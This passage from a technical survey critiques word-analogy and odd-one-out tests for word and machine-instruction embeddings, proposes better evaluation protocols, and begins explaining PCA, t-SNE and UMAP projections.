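The offsets are (0, 1) and (0, 2.2), which point in the same direction. Adding the first offset to b gives d = (10, 1). The cosine of d with b is 0.995, its cosine with b* is 0.993, and its cosines with a and a* are about 0.2. The nearest word is therefore b, so the literal answer would be of the form "man is to woman as king is to king". The usual test excludes b from the candidates, so b* is the nearest remaining word and the question counts as correct.

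The exclusion can also let a wrong offset pass the test. If a and a* swap places, the first offset becomes (0, −1) and d becomes (10, −1), which moves d away from b*. The cosine of d with b* is still 0.950, so the test again returns b* unless another candidate word lies within about 18 degrees of d.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens with real words. He tested skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia, using questions from the Google set. With no words excluded, the nearest word to d was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so the test almost never produced the right answer.

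Linzen then compared the usual test with simpler rules that keep the exclusions but drop part of the arithmetic:

- "Only b" returns the nearest neighbour of b and ignores the other pair altogether.
- "Ignore a" returns the word closest to a* + b.
- "Opposite" subtracts the offset from b when it should add it.

The table gives the average accuracy of the additive rule and two of the baselines for three sets of vectors. The sets differ in how many words on each side of a word counted as its neighbours during training.

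| Neighbours on each side | Additive rule | Ignore a | Only b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The vectors with the lowest accuracy gained the most from the offset, so they gave the best evidence that the offset is consistent. Anyone choosing among the three by accuracy alone would have rejected them.

Averages also hide large differences between relations. For plurals, "only b" was right 70% of the time and even "opposite" was right 45%, so a high score on plurals mostly reflects how close "bananas" is to "banana". The baselines did poorly on superlatives (bad, worst), so the additive rule's success there means more.

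Linzen also checked the test by reversing every question. If the offset from debug to debugging is consistent, the offset from debugging to debug must be equally consistent, and accuracy should stay the same. It fell by 11 percentage points on average. For common capitals it fell from 0.90 to 0.53, and for American cities and their states from 0.69 to 0.17. The second drop is probably because many cities share one state, so their offsets to it can't all be equal. But across relations, the changes in accuracy also correlated with the changes in the "only b" baseline, at 0.72, which suggests that the test in large part measures how crowded the neighbourhood of b is.

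Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, expressed the same imbalance in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Picking one word out of 400,000 takes 18.6 bits. On the Google set, knowing that the answer is close to b supplied about 15.3 bits, and the offset added about 1.8. The offset added only 0.5 bits for plurals but 5.1 for superlatives, where it raised his smoothed accuracy measure from 1.3% to 46.6%.

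### Measuring the offsets directly

The baselines show that the test rewards the wrong things, but they leave open whether the offsets are consistent. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated these questions. Write o_a for a* − a and o_b for b* − b. Apart from a factor for the vectors' lengths, the similarity between d and the correct answer is

b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

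The first term measures how similar the two words of the second pair are, and the third does not involve the correct answer. Only the middle term compares the offsets. In standard word2vec embeddings trained with skip-gram, the first term was the largest, and the middle term was almost always smaller, though positive.

The same algebra explains why b usually wins when the test allows it. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b only if

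o_a · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must therefore be above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Real offsets are rarely that well aligned. In the two-dimensional example, the test returned b because the first offset was too short. Some earlier critics of the test had suggested that short offsets were part of the problem with real words too. Fournier and colleagues disagreed, because the offsets in real embeddings are about as long as the word vectors but point in different directions.

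A cosine of 0.3 between offsets could still be a meaningful regularity, so the researchers needed a standard of comparison. They defined two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of all pairs in a relation:

OCS = average of cos(o_i, o_j) over all i ≠ j

However, a high score doesn't show that the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country. In a small example, France is at (1, 0), China at (1, 1), Paris at (11, 0) and Beijing at (11, 1). The offsets from each country to its own capital are both (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. If France is paired with Beijing and China with Paris, the offsets become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is still 0.98. The mismatched offsets are nearly parallel because the countries are in one region and the capitals in another.

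The pairing consistency score removes this effect by comparing the true pairs with shuffled ones. Each shuffle keeps the start words in place and reassigns the end words so that no true pair remains. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen true offsets have a higher cosine than two randomly chosen shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. It is 0.5 if the correct pairing makes no difference and 1 if every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

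Fournier and colleagues applied both scores to a larger test set called BATS, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. These are the results for word2vec:

| Type of relation | Accuracy, usual test | Accuracy, question words allowed | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (plurals, verb forms) | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
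| Word formation (prefixes, suffixes) | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts (capitals, animal sounds) | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflection, the true offsets are clearly more parallel than the shuffled ones, although accuracy falls from 0.686 to 0.099 when the test allows the question words as answers. For facts, most of the apparent alignment remains after shuffling (0.170 of 0.198), so it comes mainly from the grouping of words into classes. Accuracy on facts does not fall when the question words are allowed. A likely reason is that the usual rule forbids the correct answer to some of these questions because it already appears in the question, as when two animals make the same sound.

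The choice of measure also changes which embeddings look best. On inflection, word2vec scored 0.686 in the usual test, while Numberbatch, a set of embeddings built partly from a knowledge base, scored 0.360. But Numberbatch had the higher pairing consistency, 0.924 against 0.851. Fournier and colleagues concluded that the usual test should be abandoned, but that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities.

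### What can be said for the test

Some criticism of analogy tests goes further than this evidence allows. As Linzen acknowledged, any sensible person answering "man is to woman as king is to what?" would rule out the three given words. Excluding them is reasonable in a program meant to solve analogy questions, but it becomes a problem when someone presents the program's score as a measurement of the vector space.

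Closeness to b is relevant too, because if being a capital is the main difference between Paris and France, their vectors should otherwise be alike. The offset also contributes. In Linzen's experiments the additive rule beat the baselines for every relation, and a contribution of 1.8 bits corresponds to about three and a half times the accuracy. Once the neighbourhood of b has narrowed 400,000 words to about ten, there isn't much left for any offset to narrow down.

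Requiring parallel offsets may also be too strict. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) assumes only that a flat boundary can separate a relation's start words from its end words, and it recovers regularities from offsets that point in varied directions. This method is useful for finding related words, but it gives weaker evidence about a relation, because a boundary would separate countries from capitals even if every capital were matched with the wrong country.

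The defence is strongest for inflection, where the shuffled comparison supports it. It is weak for facts and weaker still for synonyms and antonyms, so the general claim that an embedding space "captures analogies" is too broad to be useful.

### Why linear analogies arise

Skip-gram training involves no relations between pairs, so it isn't obvious why offsets should be consistent. Levy and Goldberg built vectors without a neural network, where each number records how strongly the word is associated with one particular neighbour at one particular position. Using the multiplicative rule, they correctly answered 68.2% of the Google questions with these vectors, compared with 66.7% with neural embeddings. This strongly suggests that the regularities are present in the statistics of the text and that neural training preserves them.

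The usual measure of association is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other and P(i) is the probability of word i. It is positive for words that meet more often than chance would predict. Earlier theories relied on ratios of such probabilities. They assumed that any third word, "beard" for example, favours king over queen by the same factor as it favours man over woman. If that held exactly for every third word, and the vectors kept all the information in the PMI table, then king − man + woman would equal queen. But real ratios are only roughly equal and real embeddings compress the table, so this leaves open how well the analogy should hold in practice.

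Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offered a model that fills the gap. Each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, written as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects which words occur together, independently of the others. The ratio P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) is then a product of d factors, one for each attribute, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

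PMI(i, j) = f_1(i, j) + f_2(i, j) + … + f_d(i, j)

where f_k depends only on the two words' values for attribute k. A table with this simple structure has at most d + 1 independent patterns. Vectors that reproduce it turn out to be weighted lists of the attributes, plus a constant, so arithmetic on the attributes carries over to the vectors. With the attributes in the order royal, male:

king − man + woman = (+1, +1) − (−1, +1) + (−1, −1) = (+1, −1) = queen

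In the model this holds exactly if the vectors have enough dimensions. Without the logarithm, the table also contains patterns for combinations of attributes, and these can spoil the analogies as the vectors gain dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues tested this prediction on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and vectors based on the logarithm did better than those based on the raw ratios.

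The model also explains a surprising earlier result. Researchers had removed every sentence from a text that contained both words of a pair such as king and queen or man and woman. The words still appeared separately in other sentences, and the gender analogy still held. Korchinski and colleagues similarly deleted the entries for such pairs from the Wikipedia table, and accuracy fell only slightly.

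This is because the deleted entries are a tiny part of the evidence. With eight attributes, the model has 2⁸ = 256 possible words and a table of 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so the deletion removes 256 entries, or 0.4%. The other entries still show that king and man share some neighbours that queen and woman lack.

Real language is messier than the model, because a word such as "bank" has several meanings with different attributes, and some attributes apply only to certain kinds of words. The model still worked with a lot of random noise and without most of its vocabulary, which makes it more believable as an account of real text.

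If this explanation is right, a positive analogy result is evidence about the training text as much as about the network. It shows that an attribute affects words' surroundings in a regular way and that the embeddings preserve that regularity. The deletion experiments show that an analogy can appear even when no training text mentions the two words together. The offset therefore doesn't only record phrases like "king and queen", and a correct answer is poor evidence that the network has learned a fact about that particular pair. A correct answer also doesn't show that later layers use the offset. Compilers also place instructions in regular surroundings, so analogies between machine instructions could arise in the same way.

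### Good analogies from language models

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, posted in March 2026, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues separate the quality of a system's analogies from the geometry of its internal vectors. They gave 846 analogy problems that people had answered in an earlier experiment to six language models from 2025. They then asked 390 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well the answers preserved the relation.

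Raters preferred five of the six models' answers to the human ones, by up to 0.18 points on average. The advantage came from the many uncommon, weak answers people gave. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answer from each side, no model was significantly better than people.

They tested the parallelogram with GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 based on co-occurrence counts. Overall, a rule that ranked words only by their similarity to the third word predicted the answers of both people and models better than the parallelogram did. This agrees with Linzen's finding that closeness accounts for much of the parallelogram's success. In the ratings, however, the models' advantage grew where their answers fitted the GloVe parallelogram better than the human ones did, and it shrank slightly where their answers were merely closer to the third word. The offset therefore helps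 to predict whether others will think an analogy is good, even though closeness is the better predictor of which word someone will say.

Liu and colleagues then looked for parallelograms in the internal vectors of the four open models. Alignment there predicted the ratings much less well, with a standardised effect of 0.094 for the best model and about 0.04 or less for the other three, compared with 0.193 for GloVe. They therefore found little evidence that the models solve analogies by vector arithmetic. The relation could still be present in a form this measurement misses, since they looked only at vectors for single words, alone or within the analogy. But a system can evidently give good analogies without clear parallelograms in its word vectors, so a failed analogy test does not show that a network lacks the relation.

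### A protocol for analogy tests

For someone who wants to know whether an embedding space encodes a relation, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect at least several dozen pairs for each relation before looking at any vectors, and report the number of pairs as well as the number of questions. BATS, with 50 pairs per relation, is a reasonable model.
2. Report accuracy with the question items allowed as answers and with them excluded. If only the second figure is high, the offset alone does not lead to the answer.
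3. Run the "only b" and "ignore a" baselines with the same exclusions, and report how far the additive rule exceeds them for each relation separately. Reversing the questions is a cheap further check.
4. Compute the cosines between offsets directly, for true pairs and for shuffled ones. This comparison should carry the most weight, because neither the closeness of b to b* nor the grouping of words into classes can produce a difference on its own.
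5. Repeat the analysis on random embeddings, as with any other measure of what training has added.
6. Read the wrong answers. Levy and Goldberg's neural embeddings gave "Fresno" as a wrong answer 82 times to questions about cities and states, and such repeated answers made up 39% of all their errors.

When researchers can write the candidate answers by hand, including tempting wrong ones makes the test harder to pass by similarity alone. *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) did this for sentence embeddings. One question pairs "There is no deer jumping a fence" with "A deer is jumping over the fence", then gives "There is no boy hitting the football". The right answer is "A boy is hitting the football", but the candidates also include "A boy is not hitting the football". A method that only picked the candidate most similar to the third sentence would probably choose the wrong one.

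The shuffled pairs also provide a p-value. A researcher can re-pair the words at random many times, allowing any pairing, and calculate the fraction of re-pairings in which the average cosine between offsets is at least as high as for the true pairs. The number of pairs limits the strength of this evidence. Three pairs can be matched in only six ways, so even a perfect result would arise by chance one time in six, while ten pairs allow more than 3.6 million matchings.

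## Analogy and odd-one-out tests on machine instructions

Chua and colleagues published two analogies between EKLAVYA's instruction embeddings. In the first, `push %edi` is to `pop %edi` as `push %esi` is to `pop %esi`. In the second, `sub $0x30,%rsp` is to `add $0x30,%rsp` as `sub $0x20,%rsp` is to `add $0x20,%rsp`. An expert would accept both relations. The register rsp holds the address of the top of the stack, which grows towards lower addresses, so a function subtracts from rsp to reserve space when it starts and adds the same amount back before it returns.

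The evidence for the analogies is that the two distances were nearly equal. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the push and the pop was about the same for edi as for esi, and the subtraction and addition behaved likewise for the two constants. This is much weaker than showing that the offsets are equal. Take four vectors:

a = (1, 0), a* = (0, 1), b = (0, 1), b* = (1, 0)

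Both pairs have a cosine distance of 1, but their offsets, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), point in opposite directions. Adding the first offset to b gives (−1, 2), which is far from b*.

Random vectors would often pass this test too. In 256 dimensions, the size of EKLAVYA's embeddings, the cosine between two random directions usually lies within about 0.12 of zero. Nearly all cosine distances between random vectors are therefore close to 1 and to each other.

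Chua and colleagues also didn't report a success rate over a fixed set of questions, so readers can't tell how many other pairs would have failed. With only two pairs, even perfectly parallel offsets would occur by chance half the time. Neither relation has much to do with counting a function's arguments. `push %edi` exists only in 32-bit code, where the usual convention passes arguments on the stack, and the second analogy concerns the size of a function's workspace. Skip-gram training could produce both analogies just because some instructions occur at the start of functions and others at the end.

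### Analogies between processor families

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation Inspired Binary Code Similarity Comparison beyond Function Pairs*, looked for analogies between x86 and ARM, the processor family used in most phones. They trained one skip-gram embedding on x86 code and another on ARM code. They then picked eight x86 instructions, at random by their account, and used their own knowledge to choose an ARM counterpart for each. For the instructions that add to and subtract from the stack pointer, they reported two approximate equalities:

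- The distance between the ARM addition and the ARM subtraction is about the same as the distance between their x86 counterparts.
- The distance between the two additions is about the same as the distance between the two subtractions.

This covers all four sides of the supposed parallelogram, whereas Chua and colleagues compared only two. But the four vectors above also meet both conditions. If they stood for ARM addition, ARM subtraction, x86 addition and x86 subtraction, in that order, ARM addition would have the same vector as x86 subtraction.

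The second equality has a further problem because the two embeddings came from separate training runs. Skip-gram predictions depend only on dot products within one embedding, so rotating the whole x86 embedding would leave its predictions unchanged but alter every cosine between an x86 and an ARM instruction. Those cosines therefore largely reflect the random starting vectors. Zuo and colleagues reported finding many more such analogies by hand but did not count the failures.

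Two of the six researchers soon helped replace the separate embeddings with a joint one. In *A Cross-Architecture Instruction Embedding Model for Natural Language Processing-Inspired Binary Code Analysis*, Redmond, Luo and Zeng (2018) trained a model on 202,252 pairs of basic blocks, which are straight runs of instructions with one entry and one exit. Each pair came from the same source code, with one block compiled for x86 and the other for ARM. The model learned to predict each instruction from its neighbours and from the neighbours of the instruction at the corresponding position in the other block, which makes distances between x86 and ARM instructions meaningful.

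Their test set was also better defined. They decided which opcodes (the part of an instruction that names the operation, such as `add`) were similar across the two families, again from their own knowledge. They then labelled pairs of instructions accordingly and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity. This gave an AUC of 0.723. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen similar pair ranks above a randomly chosen dissimilar one, so guessing would give 0.5. Within a single family, with 50 similar and 50 dissimilar pairs, the AUC was 0.828 for ARM and 0.749 for x86. With so few pairs, either figure could easily be off by 0.08 or more, so the difference between them means little.

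This test measures similarity without using offsets, so it is no longer an analogy test. The labels are also coarse. Redmond and colleagues listed the nearest x86 neighbours of the ARM instruction `LDR r0,[r5+0]`, which loads a value from memory into a register. The closest was `MOVL [rbp],eax`, which does the opposite and writes a register's value to memory (their notation, unlike EKLAVYA's, puts the destination first). They considered the match very relevant because x86's `mov` can also load. The nearest x86 neighbour of an ARM addition was also a write to memory, and an x86 addition came second.

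### Finding the odd one out

Later work mostly dropped analogies in favour of odd-one-out tests, which need only categories and can run on thousands of examples. *PALMTREE* (Li, Qu and Yin, 2021) followed a reference manual to sort x86 instructions by opcode into 12 categories, including data movement, shifts, jumps and floating-point arithmetic. Each of 50,000 questions had four instructions from one category and one from another, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A script computed the cosine distance between each pair of the five instructions' vectors and picked the instruction farthest from the rest.

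A second test used ten categories based on the number and kind of operands, such as "two registers" or "a register and a constant". These are the accuracies:

| Embedding | Opcode test | Operand test |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, one vector per whole instruction | 0.269 | 0.256 |
| Instruction2Vec | 0.863 | 0.860 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.865 | 0.542 |
| PalmTree, first training task only | 0.855 | 0.785 |
| PalmTree, first two tasks | 0.870 | 0.808 |
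| PalmTree, all three tasks | 0.871 | 0.944 |

PalmTree's first task is to fill in hidden parts of instructions, and the second is to predict whether two instructions occur near each other. In the third, it is given two instructions, one of which uses a value the other produces, and predicts whether they are in the right order.

Word2vec, the embedding in the table closest to EKLAVYA's, scored barely above guessing. This doesn't fit well with the idea that whole-instruction skip-gram vectors capture many meaningful relations. The Instruction2Vec result raises just as much doubt about the test itself. Li and colleagues describe Instruction2Vec as a hand-designed encoding that numbers the parts of each instruction and has no information that `add` and `sub` are both arithmetic, yet it came within 0.01 of PalmTree on opcodes. When they fed the embeddings to EKLAVYA's network, the order reversed,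 with word2vec reaching an accuracy of 0.856 and Instruction2Vec 0.311.

Two later systems took over the test. Artuso, Mormando and colleagues (2022), in *BinBert*, presented a Transformer that trains on short instruction sequences together with formulas for what they compute. One of their sample questions consists of `add eax,ebx`, `sub ebx,ecx`, `imul ecx,edx`, `add eax,5` and `call printf`, where the call is the odd one out. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kTrans*, added facts from the processor's manual to the input of another Transformer. Both teams used 50,000 questions per test and retrained PalmTree on their own data. Each cell gives the opcode accuracy and then the operand accuracy:

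| Tested by | word2vec | PalmTree | BinBert | kTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.269 / 0.256 | 0.871 / 0.944 | – | – |
| Artuso and colleagues | – | 0.792 / 0.711 | 0.835 / 0.862 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.840 / 0.846 | 0.829 / 0.847 | – | 0.861 / 0.866 |

Each team's own embedding came first in its own tests. PalmTree's operand score ranged from 0.711 to 0.944 across these tests, a difference much wider than most gaps between competing embeddings. Sampling noise can't explain that range, because the standard deviation was under 0.003 when Artuso and colleagues repeated their test on ten fresh sets of 50,000 questions. The teams used different training code, different ways of simplifying instructions and somewhat different questions, so scores from different papers can't be compared.

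Word2vec's score probably rose from 0.269 to 0.840 because the four similar instructions in Zhu and colleagues' opcode test had the same opcode, while Li and colleagues had required only the same category. Zhu and colleagues represented each instruction by averaging the separate vectors of its opcode and operands, so instructions with the same opcode shared part of their vectors. Suppose every opcode and operand has a random vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Two instructions with three parts each that share only their opcode then have a cosine of 1/3, and two that share nothing have a cosine of 0. The odd one out is therefore often obvious before any training. None of the three papers reports a score for random vectors, which would have shown how much of the 0.840 comes from training.

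kTrans had an additional advantage. Its input includes the type of each opcode and operand, which is almost exactly what the two tests ask about. Its 86.1% on opcodes and 86.56% on operands therefore show mainly that this information survives in the output.

### Spelling and behaviour

The spelling of an instruction partly reveals its category. In Li and colleagues' list, every conditional-set instruction begins with `set`, every jump with `j`, every conditional move with `cmov` and every floating-point instruction with `f`. BinBert can use these prefixes directly because it splits rare opcodes into fragments, so `cmovz` becomes `cmov` and `z`. Operand categories are also visible in the text, since memory operands have square brackets around them.

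When spelling and behaviour suggest different groupings, the categories tend to follow the manual's headings. For example, `inc eax` and `add eax,1` are in different categories even though both add one to a register. `push` and `pop` are in the same category despite having opposite effects. A network that grouped instructions by their effect on the registers would therefore score lower.

Still, spelling can't explain all of the results. Artuso and colleagues trained a second version of BinBert on the same instruction sequences without the formulas. It split instructions in the same way but scored 72.6% on opcodes and 74.8% on operands, about 11 points lower on each than the first version. PalmTree's third training task raised its operand accuracy from 0.808 to 0.944 with no change in how it processes instructions. It is more informative to compare versions of one model, with the questions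 and text processing held fixed, than to compare models from different teams.

Odd-one-out tests and analogy tests also cover only the categories or relations that experts supply. Both will miss a regularity that a network may have learned but that no manual lists, such as the order in which one compiler emits push instructions. Li and colleagues considered it an advantage that the tests need no human ratings, because manuals document what each instruction does. This makes the answers more objective, but someone still has to choose which documented properties to use.

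### Rare instructions and changing roles

EKLAVYA treats each whole instruction, such as `sub $0x30,%rsp`, as a single word. Artuso and colleagues point out that a constant can fill 64 bits, so there are 2⁶⁴ different instructions for putting a constant into one particular register. Most possible instructions never appear in the training code, and many of the rest appear only a few times, so their vectors stay close to their random starting points. An analogy between common instructions like `push %edi` and `pop %edi` reveals little about the rare or unseen ones.

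Zuo and colleagues built a vocabulary from 39 million x86 instructions and checked two new programs against it. Without any simplification, 90% of the programs' instructions were missing from the vocabulary. When they replaced numbers with 0 and names with placeholders, the missing share fell to 3.7%.

This fix can make an analogy trivially true. If every constant becomes 0, `sub $0x30,%rsp` and `sub $0x20,%rsp` become identical and have the same vector, as do the two additions. EKLAVYA's second analogy would then hold exactly, whatever the network had learned. PalmTree replaces only large constants, while kTrans replaces them all.

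The meaning of a constant also depends on its position. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 0x4d0, which is a place on the stack in `[rbp-0x4d0]` and an ordinary number in `mov eax,0x4d0`. Numbers of this kind made up 45.7% and 40.9% of all operands in the paper's two collections of programs. Its system, NumAnchor, works out beforehand whether a number refers to code, data or the stack, and passes this to the network along with the number's location.

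They tested the resulting embeddings with probes instead of odd-one-out questions. The probes recovered locations with 98.7% accuracy and matched jumps and calls to their targets with AUCs of 0.932 and 0.907. The program determines the correct answers to these probes, so researchers don't have to defend a list of categories. But NumAnchor supplies location information in the input, so recovering it shows only that the network kept it.

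The same instruction can also play different roles. In 32-bit code, `push %edi` may save the caller's value of edi or pass an argument to another function. The instruction `lea` computes an address, but compilers also use it for ordinary arithmetic. Artuso and colleagues show that the next instruction can reveal which use is intended. In a version of their example with simpler operands, `lea eax,[ebx+4*ecx]` is followed by either `mov edi,eax`, which uses the result as a number, or `mov edi,[eax]`, which uses it as an address. A fixed embedding represents both roles with the same vector.

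The neighbouring instructions that skip-gram training learns from can also be misleading. Compilers reorder instructions to keep the processor busy, and in one of Li and colleagues' examples a comparison ends up among unrelated instructions. As Maier and colleagues explain in their formal definition, some newer embeddings make an instruction's vector depend on the rest of its sequence. An analogy test for these embeddings must also specify the surrounding code, because `push %edi` no longer has a single vector.

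### A question set for one relation

A researcher can turn EKLAVYA's second analogy into a proper test by pairing `sub $N,%rsp` with `add $N,%rsp` for each constant N where both instructions occur at least, say, 100 times in the training code. A script collects the pairs, so the researcher doesn't choose the examples, and the threshold excludes vectors that training has barely changed. Since workspace sizes are usually multiples of 8, a large collection of programs should yield a few dozen pairs. Pushes and pops in 64-bit code would yield at most sixteen, one for each general-purpose register.

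The candidate answers should include plausible wrong ones, such as an addition to rsp with a different constant and an addition of N to another register. An embedding that only separates additions from subtractions will then choose some wrong answers. As with word analogies, accuracy should be reported both with the question's own items allowed as answers and with them excluded.

The main measurement again compares the cosine between offsets for true pairs and for shuffled ones, such as `sub $0x30,%rsp` with `add $0x20,%rsp`. If shuffling makes no difference, the embedding separates the start of a function from its end but does not connect the two uses of the same constant. This seems the more likely outcome for whole-instruction skip-gram vectors, because the two instructions are usually too far apart in the code to share neighbours.

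For embeddings that average the parts of an instruction, even this comparison fails. The constant and the register cancel, so the offset is

(v_add + v_N + v_rsp)/3 − (v_sub + v_N + v_rsp)/3 = (v_add − v_sub)/3

for every N. All the true offsets are identical, with a cosine of exactly 1, even if the vectors of the parts are random. Shuffled pairs leave the two constants in the difference, and if the random vectors are at right angles, the cosine between two shuffled offsets with four different constants is only 0.5. A random embedding would get a perfect score for pairing consistency. The control therefore has to be the same averaging procedure with random parts, and a trained embedding of this kind cannot beat it on this relation.

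A relation that cuts across spelling avoids the problem. Here is an odd-one-out question of this type, in EKLAVYA's notation:

```
inc   %rax
add   $1,%rax
lea   1(%rax),%rax
sub   $-1,%rax
add   $-1,%rax
```

The first four instructions add one to rax and the last subtracts one. A method that compares instructions by their shared parts would probably pick `inc`, because the true odd one out shares its opcode with the second instruction and its constant with the fourth. The reverse question has four instructions that subtract one and a single instruction that adds one, `sub $-1,%rax`, so a bias toward one opcode can't raise the score on both questions. Repeating the questions with other registers gives a larger sample, although the minimum frequency will exclude some forms that compilers rarely produce.

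The wrong answers need to be examined here too. `lea` leaves the processor's condition flags unchanged, while the other four instructions set them, and a later conditional jump may depend on those flags. An embedding that singles out `lea` gives the wrong answer to the question as written, but it may have captured this difference in behaviour.

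## Projecting vectors onto a plane with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

To look for regularities that analogy and odd-one-out questions don't cover, researchers often plot the vectors as points on a plane, colour each point by some property and check whether points of the same colour group together. This kind of plot is called a projection. An EKLAVYA instruction vector has 256 numbers and a point on a plane has two, so every projection loses information, and which information it loses depends on the method.

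### Four points that do not fit on a page

Four points in three-dimensional space can each be exactly 1 away from the other three, but no drawing on a plane keeps all six distances equal. Three of the points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of 1, but the only place equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is 0.58 from each. A square comes closer to equal distances, with four sides of 1 and two diagonals of 1.41. No other arrangement has a smaller ratio of longest to shortest distance, because among any four points on a plane, some three form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least 1.41 times as long as the shorter of the other two.

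More dimensions make this worse. In 256 dimensions, 257 points can all be equally far apart, and random vectors come close to this. If they have length 1, two of them are usually between 1.33 and 1.50 apart.

A plane can't always keep neighbours closer together than other pairs, even when exact distances don't matter. Suppose one point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other, and the drawing must put neighbours less than 1 cm apart and all other pairs at least 1 cm apart. Any two of the six must then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the central point. This is impossible, because the six angles between adjacent neighbours would add up to more than 360 degrees.

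Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that for nearly all patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the pattern grows with the logarithm of n, even if the drawing lets neighbours and non-neighbours overlap somewhat. They also cite an older result for exact recovery in ordinary space, where nearly all patterns on 37 or more points need at least n/15 dimensions, or 32 for 472 points. But in most of these patterns, each point has about half of the others as neighbours. Real embeddings probably have more structure, and some structured patterns, such as chains and separate tight groups, fit on a plane easily. The theorem is a good reason to measure how much each plot distorts the neighbourhoods, but we can't use it to predict the amount.

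### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. It subtracts the average vector m from every vector and computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − m)(x_i − m)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its component. A PCA plot uses the two components with the largest eigenvalues as its axes. The share of variance it keeps is

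(λ_1 + λ_2) / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_256)

For 1,000 vectors of 256 independent random numbers, the first two principal components capture less than 2% of the variance. A plot that keeps so little can hide much of how the vectors differ, so the share of variance should be reported with the plot.

The four equidistant points vary equally in all directions, so projecting them onto any plane keeps two thirds of their variance. They look like a square from one direction and like a triangle with the fourth point in the middle from another. Someone who sees the triangle could easily conclude that the fourth item is a blend of the other three.

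PCA drops coordinates without stretching anything, so two points are never farther apart on the plot than in the original space. A gap on a PCA plot is therefore real, although it may be small compared with distances that the plot omits. Overlap is much weaker evidence that two points are close, since points at the same spot may differ along any of the other 254 components.

### t-SNE, step by step

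Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It has no fixed axes. It starts from a rough layout and moves the points until closeness on the plane matches closeness in the original space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, define the calculation as follows:

1. For each point i, turn the distances to all other points into probabilities:
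   p(j|i) = exp(−|x_j − x_i|² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−|x_k − x_i|² / 2σ_i²)
2. Choose each width σ_i so that the entropy of these probabilities, in bits, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, a number that the user sets.
3. Average the two directions: P_ij = (p(i|j) + p(j|i)) / 2n.
4. For a layout y_1, …, y_n on the plane, compute
   Q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ_(k≠l) (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹
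5. Move the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij), which measures how badly Q matches P.

Perplexity is roughly a point's effective number of neighbours. Suppose a point has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, their entropy is 0.79 bits, and the perplexity is 2^0.79, or about 1.7. A higher perplexity requires a larger σ, which gives the more distant points more weight.

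The formula in step 4 has a heavier tail than the one in step 1. If we ignore the denominators, a distance of 3 in the original space (with σ = 1) gives a similarity of 0.011, while a pair on the plane must be 9.4 apart for its similarity to fall that low. t-SNE widens gaps in this way by design, because a plane has so little room for moderately distant points.

The divergence increases more when the layout separates true neighbours than when it places distant points close together. If a pair has P = 0.01 and the layout gives it Q = 0.001, its term in the sum is 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023. If the values are swapped, the term is −0.002, and the only penalty is indirect. Because all the Q values add up to 1, a higher Q for a false neighbour leaves less for the true ones.

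Most t-SNE programs begin with early exaggeration, multiplying every P_ij by a constant, usually 12, so that neighbours gather quickly. The final layout is a local optimum, so a different starting layout can lead to a different one.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) dates from 2018 and works from a list of each point's k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The link from point i to its neighbour j has the weight

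w(j|i) = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

where d_ij is the distance between them and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets the full weight of 1, even if it is very far away. UMAP merges the two directions into one weight, a + b − ab, and then arranges the points so that linked ones attract each other. Each point also repels a random selection of the others.

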